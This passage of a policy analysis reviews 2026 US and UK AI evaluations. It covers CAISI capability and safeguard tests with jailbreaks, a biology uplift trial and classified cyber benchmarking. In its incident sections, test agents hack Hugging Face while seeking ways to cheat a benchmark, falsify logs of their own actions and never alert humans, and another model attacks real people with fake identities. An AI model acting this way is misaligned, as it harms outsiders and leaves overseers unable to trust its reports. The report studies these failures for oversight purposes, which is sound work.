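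| Comparison models | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, V4 and some others | GLM-5.2 and leading American models |
| Held back | The tasks in two non-public benchmarks | One set of programming tasks, the hijacking scenarios, the cyber misuse requests, the biology questions | The attack code and logs, the hosting problem |

CAISI was least open about biology. It described its biology test in two sentences and did not say how many questions it asked. It said the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that gives detailed but wrong answers would look as dangerous as one that gives correct ones. The test shows that GLM-5.2 answers more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models do, but not whether its answers would help anybody. CAISI has good reason to keep the questions private, but the number of questions would not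 help an attacker, and readers need it to judge how precise the result is.

The cyber safeguard test was also private, but CAISI described it much better. It used 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, first on their own and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But when CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building working attack code, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused, even over exchanges of up to 300 messages. Publishing only the first result would have made GLM-5.2 look quite safe. Even the two results together understate the risk, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

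### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI combines each model's results into a single number using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. A plain average is misleading when students have taken different exams, because 80% on an easy exam may show less ability than 50% on a hard one. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that only strong students answer correctly is rated as difficult, and a student gets more credit for answering it correctly. If the exams share enough questions or students, examiners can put everyone on one scale.

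For CAISI the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, so a subject with thousands of questions doesn't count more than one with fifty.

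The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. CAISI scales ability scores so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose Model B solves a task half the time and Model A scores 200 points higher. Model A's odds are then 10^(200/400), or about 3.2, times Model B's, so it solves the task about 76% of the time (3.2 ÷ 4.2). With a 400-point lead, its odds would be 10 to 1, or about 91%.

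This conversion works for one task at a time but not for the percentage score on a whole benchmark, because most benchmarks contain some tasks that are far too easy or too hard for the models being compared. Suppose half the tasks are 400 points below Model B's level and half are 400 points above it. Model B solves 91% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, which averages 50%. Model A, which is 200 points stronger, solves 97% and 24%, which averages 60%. A 200-point gap can therefore look small in a table of benchmark scores.

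In the May report, V4 scored 800 points, give or take 28. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6's odds of solving it would be about 3 to 1 and GPT-5.5's about 14 to 1. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, give or take 46, which is too close to V4 to say with confidence which is better. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other models.

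Readers also have to check what each margin of error means. The figures of 28 and 46 points are 95% intervals, but the margins beside the benchmark scores in the GLM-5.2 report seem to be standard errors, which are about half as wide. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on 285 hacking challenges, with a margin of 2.9 points, which matches the usual formula for one standard error.

A single ability number also can't show that a model is stronger in some areas than others. A developer may train a model heavily on maths and hardly at all on hacking. CAISI dealt with this in July by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks. Overall, GLM-5.2 came out level with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, but on the cyber scale it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The cyber scale is more relevant to officials who are worried about cyberattacks, but it only ranks models against each other and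 doesn't measure how much damage any of them could do.

### The dispute over the DeepSeek report

CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek itself reported results level with those of models only about two months old. Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, that the large gap CAISI found came mainly from three of the nine benchmarks.

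The published scores support this. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on one of the two science tests and all three maths tests, and was at most 5 points behind on two others. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the remaining three, and Brand and Lambert criticised each one. The first was a set of hacking challenges, where CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and used item response theory to estimate the rest. The second was PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. The third was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboards. Brand and Lambert preferred an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar statistical method on other benchmarks and puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. They disagreed about how well either figure reflects real performance, because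 Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

CAISI ran its own tests because developers may train on public questions and because they choose which results to advertise. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand and had not picked them for their results. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes another NIST programme that also uses hidden test data.

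The Chinese models may score lower on the private tests because they are worse at rewriting a whole program, which is a different task from fixing one bug, so a low score doesn't prove that a model memorised the public tests. If the private tests were faulty, though, we would expect the gap to disappear on public ones, but it remains on the hacking challenges, which are public. CAISI's July table lists GLM-5.2 at 39% on them, Opus 4.8 at 48% and GPT-5.5 at 71%, and this time the scores are not marked as estimates.

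Britain's AI Security Institute provides better support. It tested GLM-5.2 on its own narrow cyber tasks and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, an older model, and the institute estimated the overall lag at four to seven months. The two governments used different tasks and reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Neither result helps verify PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI can check. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report described the test in two sentences.

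Brand and Lambert also criticized how CAISI elicited the models' abilities. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and a fixed token budget, whereas programmers use tools such as Claude Code that developers have tuned to work well with their models. Brand and Lambert argued that simple setups make models look worse than they are, citing Bun, a large software project that had been moved to another programming language in a million lines of changes. The example isn't a great fit for PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but the general point seems right. A uniform setup is reasonable for ranking models but poor for finding out the most a model can do, which a government needs to know before deciding that a model is safe to leave unrestricted.

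The report's cost comparison has problems too. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 with that of American models of similar ability. It dropped any American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the comparison excludes money spent on failed attempts. For technical reasons, it also left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the only two benchmarks that weren't public. The claim that V4 is good value therefore rests entirely on public benchmarks, which CAISI suspected of overstating V4's ability. Outsiders can object to these choices because CAISI disclosed them all.

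### What the Kimi K3 numbers support

The joint report on Kimi K3 relies on much less data. Its main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models averaged 20.

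Kimi K3's true success rate could be above zero even though it failed on all 41 vulnerabilities. If it had a 7% chance on each one, it would still fail all 41 about 5% of the time (0.93⁴¹), so rates much above 7% are hard to reconcile with the result. But a 2% rate is consistent with it, because a model with that rate would fail all 41 about 44% of the time. At 2%, an attacker who used the model on 100 similar vulnerabilities would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

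The result is very strong evidence that Kimi K3 was worse at this than the leading models. If it had been even half as successful as they were, it would have completed none of the 41 tasks only about once in 100,000 tries. This calculation treats the tasks as equally hard and independent, which they aren't. The result is much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 cannot do this at all, because all the tasks come from one piece of software and Kimi K3 got partway through many of them, with an overall score of 32%. A skilled person might be able to finish some of what it started.

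The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times against a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once, while the two best models had completed it in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. The test is therefore very weak evidence of how reliable Kimi K3 is, but slightly better evidence of how it ranks. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model with six successes, it would get one or none of their seven combined successes only about 3% of the time. Kimi K3 also made less progress on average, reaching step 17 while the leading models reached step 28.5.

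One success shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack, and attackers can try more than once. At a 10% success rate per attempt, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They added that their test network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers had built in.

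Margins of error don't account for differences in how testers set up a test. CAISI's report of 17 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report gave the same model 24%, nearly three standard errors higher, and the institutes did not explain the difference. The ranking stays the same, but if a government had set a legal threshold at 23%, the model would have been below it in one report and above it in the other, within a week.

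These results also bear on the June order against Anthropic, because they show what other tools could do. In CAISI's July table, Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. So at the time of the order, attackers probably couldn't download anything that matched Anthropic's best models at writing attack code. That supports the government's case if officials were worried about the models' full abilities, but not if Anthropic is right that the Amazon bypass unlocked only what weaker models could do.

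### The halt to publication, and what came out anyway

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models, according to NIST (2025). DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In December 2025 CAISI reported that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

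The Wall Street Journal's story about the pause in CAISI's reports appeared on 9 June 2026 and relied on unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

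Anthropic released Fable 5 on the day the Journal's story appeared, and the Commerce Department's order came three days later. If the story is right, the unit best placed to publish an unclassified account of Fable's safeguards had just been told to stay quiet. No public evidence connects that instruction to the order.

Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He based his argument mainly on competition with China, saying that CAISI's published work lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not mention the order against Anthropic. His office published a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), four days later.

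CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. Either the pause was short or it never covered Chinese models. The instruction to pause isn't public, so it's hard to say which.

The July reports had no propaganda results. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), asked about their absence in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna pointed out that under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study censorship in Chinese models and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". He also asked why CAISI had been blocked from publishing its assessments, and requested answers by 1 September.

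CAISI published another report, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By October, anyone relying on the July scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would therefore have underestimated the cyber capabilities of the models attackers could download.

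In November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong, since the centre had published its GLM-5.3 report only seven weeks earlier. In late October the company Scale AI had also published a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

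The rest of the Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), is more worrying. Two former officials said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also lacked a permanent director since July. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to suit the AI industry, but the story gives no example of this.

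### Whether reports on foreign models bias the record

In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications included four evaluations of individual models from that year, all of Chinese models. It also included a Biden-era pre-deployment test done jointly with the British institute. The June instruction can't fully explain the lack of 2026 reports devoted to American models, because the list has none from before June either.

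One innocent explanation is that anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, while American companies give the centre access under agreements that protect their secrets. Another is that tracking US–China competition in AI is one of the centre's main tasks, according to a presentation by NIST (2026), though NIST's description of the centre's role also covers evaluations of American systems.

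The reports disclose how capable American models are. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, shows that an American model was by far the best at writing attack code. CAISI also seems to have treated the Chinese models fairly. It used their developers' recommended settings and, for maths, a prompt from Z.ai that raised the score.

The record is more lopsided on safeguards. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than "tested US models". But its safeguard tests included American models only from Anthropic and OpenAI, not from Google or xAI, whose safeguards did badly in FAR.AI's tests. Someone who read only the government's reports could easily conclude that weak safeguards are a problem only in Chinese models.

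Scores for American models are also harder to check. A university that doubts CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 can download the model and run ExploitBench on it. It can't do the same for Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards off, because only Anthropic's chosen partners had access to the model. Outsiders can therefore most easily check the scores of models that the US government has no power to withdraw.

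None of the three reports has results for Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, the models that the government restricted, and this is their biggest gap. It is hard to see a security reason for leaving out all of these results. CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores on two hacking tests when the public couldn't use that model, and publishing Fable 5's scores on the same tests would have revealed no more to attackers.

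## Trials with human users and investigations of real incidents

The scores in CAISI's reports come from models working alone on set tasks. An official who reads that a model answers a sensitive biology question must still guess what a person could do with the answer. Two other kinds of evidence reduce the guesswork. In an uplift trial, researchers watch people attempt a task with and without a model. In an incident investigation, investigators reconstruct what a model did after something goes wrong in the real world.

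### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of AI help for beginners in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant experience. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Participants had four-hour laboratory sessions five days a week for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no instruction in the biology.

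The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement, which this result does not show.

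The trial leaves open whether the models made a difference. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than expected, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

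Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% of people grew the cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely for these people and these models.

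The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why the result does not clear experts or newer models

Hong and colleagues and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) both suggest that a trained biologist might have noticed the errors and asked better questions. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. Experts might instead gain less, since they need less help to begin with. Prior experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so the trial can't settle the question.

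The effect of AI assistance also depends on the kind of task. The same review cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because a model can do much of a computer task itself but cannot do the physical work of an experiment. The computer study is more relevant to concerns about designing a pathogen, and the laboratory trial is more relevant to concerns about producing one.

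Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. By the time the Commerce Department acted against Fable in June 2026, the models tested were roughly a year old. The researchers warned against treating the trial as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

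Recruitment takes up some of that time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a newer study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, invited more than 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams" of non-experts. It tested a model its developer had not yet released, so a trial can at least begin before the public gets access. But none of these trials concerned hacking, which was the stated worry about Fable.

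Hong and colleagues ran a trial about building viruses and published the tasks, the pass marks, the models and the results for each group. Their choice of a harmless virus and standard techniques probably made publication easier, but it leaves readers to judge how well the results carry over to a dangerous virus. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies whose models were tested, helped to fund the work and was represented on the board. The researchers wrote that funders had no authority over the design.

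Registering the plan in advance gives outsiders a partial check on such conflicts of interest. For example, the paper discloses that the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the sessions ended but before they knew who was in which group, so readers can judge whether the change was reasonable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

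OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the attack had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents, which nobody had told to attack the company, were looking for files that might help them cheat on the test.

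The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had done it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day.

OpenAI's report includes facts that reflect badly on the company. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were exchanging messages, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The company conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

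### What outside investigators saw

The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate account with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their account is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

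The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the examples METR found were small tests, but transcripts are investigators' main evidence, so future investigators will have to allow for tampering.

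OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on a list of seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or how well the company had responded. METR therefore could not judge the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which a regulator would probably want to examine first. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as part of a group of experts assisting its lawyers.

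METR's investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to both limits (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*). The objection is strongest on what caused the attack, because the investigators could not change one condition and run the attack again. It matters less for whether the attack happened and how big it was, since Hugging Face's own records show about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

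METR's findings changed as its access improved during the investigation. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. Checks by METR and then OpenAI indicated that these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search that raised the share to more than 90%. METR learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of their records, one of its most important findings, which it would have missed if it had published in early August.

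### The British institute's own incident

On 28 July the security team at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

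In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert, found no resulting harm, and published its account about a week later.

The test conditions explain part of what happened. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, run the tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise legitimately. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it.

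Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The counts are therefore not reliable evidence of a difference between the models.

In this first account, the evidence was still mixed, and the AI Security Institute could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional test. This matters because better-isolated tests would deal with a model that mistakes real people for part of an exercise, but a model that knowingly attacks real people could be dangerous anywhere. The institute also could not say how likely such behaviour was outside testing. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack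 and drew wider lessons about oversight.

### Cause and generality

| | Novice trial | Hugging Face incident | UK AISI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 153 people in two random groups | About 1,200 agents in contact with each other | 122 runs of a hacking exercise |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | A research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others |
| Comparison | People without AI models | None | Other models, in runs that were not independent |
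| Time from last events to publication | Six months | Just over six weeks | About a week, then a second study after about three months |

A trial is much better than an incident investigation at showing cause. The Boston trial assigned the AI models at random, so any large difference between the groups would probably have been due to the models. An incident has no such comparison group. OpenAI blamed its incident partly on impossible tasks, and its evidence for this is suggestive. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Agents with impossible tasks presumably worked longer, so these figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time.

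Both kinds of evidence are hard to generalise from. The 700 attackers in the incident were agents that copied and recruited each other, so for estimating how often something like this will happen, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Developers can search their records to find out how common a behaviour is. After misconfigured tests connected its models to the internet in four incidents, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as serious. This is useful evidence that such events were rare, though it relies on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

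Testers can also turn an incident into a repeatable test. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same general type of unauthorised attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. Officials can use results like this to compare models, which they could not do fairly from the original incident.

### How much came out within weeks

Just over six weeks after the attack ended, METR and OpenAI published a day-by-day account of it, the number of agents involved, extracts from the agents' reasoning and an analysis of what had gone wrong. OpenAI also described the software flaws the agents had exploited, after reporting them to the developer and helping to check the fixes.

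OpenAI withheld mostly commercial information. METR's report attributes most of its marked redactions to intellectual property, including details of how OpenAI had trained the research model and the size of the agents' computing budgets. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld the names of some third-party services.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are and whether the investigators thought they mattered, but not what was removed. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some judgement calls in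 the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. This admission is unusually candid, and it is a good reason not to treat an invited investigation as equivalent to one with legal powers.

UK AISI showed that a government body can also publish quickly, even about its own mistakes. Its post named the models, gave the number of runs and described the worst behaviour, but did not name the software project or the people the agents had targeted.

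The Commerce Department has published nothing comparable about the Fable bypass. It may hold intelligence that OpenAI and UK AISI did not have to protect. But the usual worry that publication would help attackers is weaker now than in June, because Anthropic has repaired the flaw and the Hugging Face reports contain far more about hacking than a summary of test results would.

### Whether an incident justifies restricting a model

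An incident can be very strong evidence of what a model can do. Hugging Face is a real company with its own security staff, whereas CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on an undefended simulated network.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about safeguards, because OpenAI and UK AISI had both switched off the filters that protect the public versions. OpenAI reported that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. These were preliminary experiments by the company with the most to gain from the result. METR did not test the claim, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

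The incidents also involved a different danger from the one behind the June order. Officials feared that hostile foreigners would use Fable for attacks, but no user asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and the research model behind most of that attack had no customers. An export licence requirement would not have prevented agents from breaking out of OpenAI's own test environment. If the June order had still been in force in late July, it might have prevented the British incident, but only by stopping a foreign government from testing Mythos 5.

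Rules about how developers and testers contain and monitor their agents fit this danger better. OpenAI and UK AISI both tightened their network controls afterwards, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Shutting down the whole model was easy to justify on the incident alone because no public users would lose access. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already introduced a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and almost five weeks before the detailed reports. The bill cited the incident and would require large developers to be able to throttle their models.

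Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would require more evidence. Testers would have to replay the incident under ordinary conditions with the public safeguards on, then repeat the test on rival models. If GPT-5.6 Sol still attacked outsiders and its rivals did not, a restriction on Sol would have a sound basis. If every leading model attacked outsiders, withdrawing Sol alone would mostly move its users to products with the same fault.

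## Classified assessments and what they can and cannot establish

OpenAI and UK AISI could largely decide for themselves how much to publish about their incidents. For the main US test of AI hacking ability, however, the test itself is classified under Executive Order 14409. Classified testing can use evidence that no public laboratory has, such as intelligence on what foreign hackers can already do, but it also leaves very few people able to point out officials' mistakes.

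### Executive Order 14409 step by step

In section 3 of the order, the White House gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the tests and a system for early access to new models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, are responsible for the work. They must consult NIST, which houses CAISI, but NIST doesn't share the lead.

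The agencies' first job is to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The process does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear risks. The agencies then set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not otherwise define the term.

The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult CISA's director and two White House officials but doesn't need their agreement. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists reads it to mean both. That reading is probably right, since the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

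The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, although Senator Budd treats this in his letter as the NSA director's choice. A developer can't use the order in court to obtain its own result, because section 5 rules out any enforceable rights. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that its developer won't hand over, so a company that declines the program probably risks the label only after release.

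The early-access scheme is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose with the government. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news stories often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no date for release to anyone else. It also has no rule for what happens if the government hasn't finished testing after 30 days, or if testers and developers disagree about a flaw. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently go ahead anyway, though it might face a backlash.

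The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's later conduct a "stark contradiction" of this promise, citing the export controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6. That seems a fair description of how companies now have to behave, but it is weaker as a legal point because the clause limits only what section 3 authorises. The Commerce Department relied on separate export-control powers, which section 5 leaves intact, so the clause gives developers little protection.

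The word "classified" appears only once in section 3, attached to the benchmarking process.

| Part of section 3 | Who is responsible | Does the order itself classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Yes |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director, after consulting others | Not expressly |
| Results for a particular model | NSA director, on the usual reading | Not expressly, and officials may share them "as appropriate" |
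| Early-access framework | The same agencies, with developers | No |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developers and the government | No |

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that by August the thresholds were classified as well, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. DiMolfetta reported that the White House had also told developers the programme would not include open-weight models. The NSA can still download these models after release and run the same tests on them. If it doesn't, its assessments will have no open-weight models for comparison.

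The order against Fable came seven weeks before the deadline for setting up these tests. Officials may have used an early version, but they cannot have based that decision on the finished process.

### What only a classified assessment can include

Nobody has published the contents of the NSA's benchmark, so it may or may not contain the kinds of material below. These kinds of material are the main reasons for a government to test in secret.

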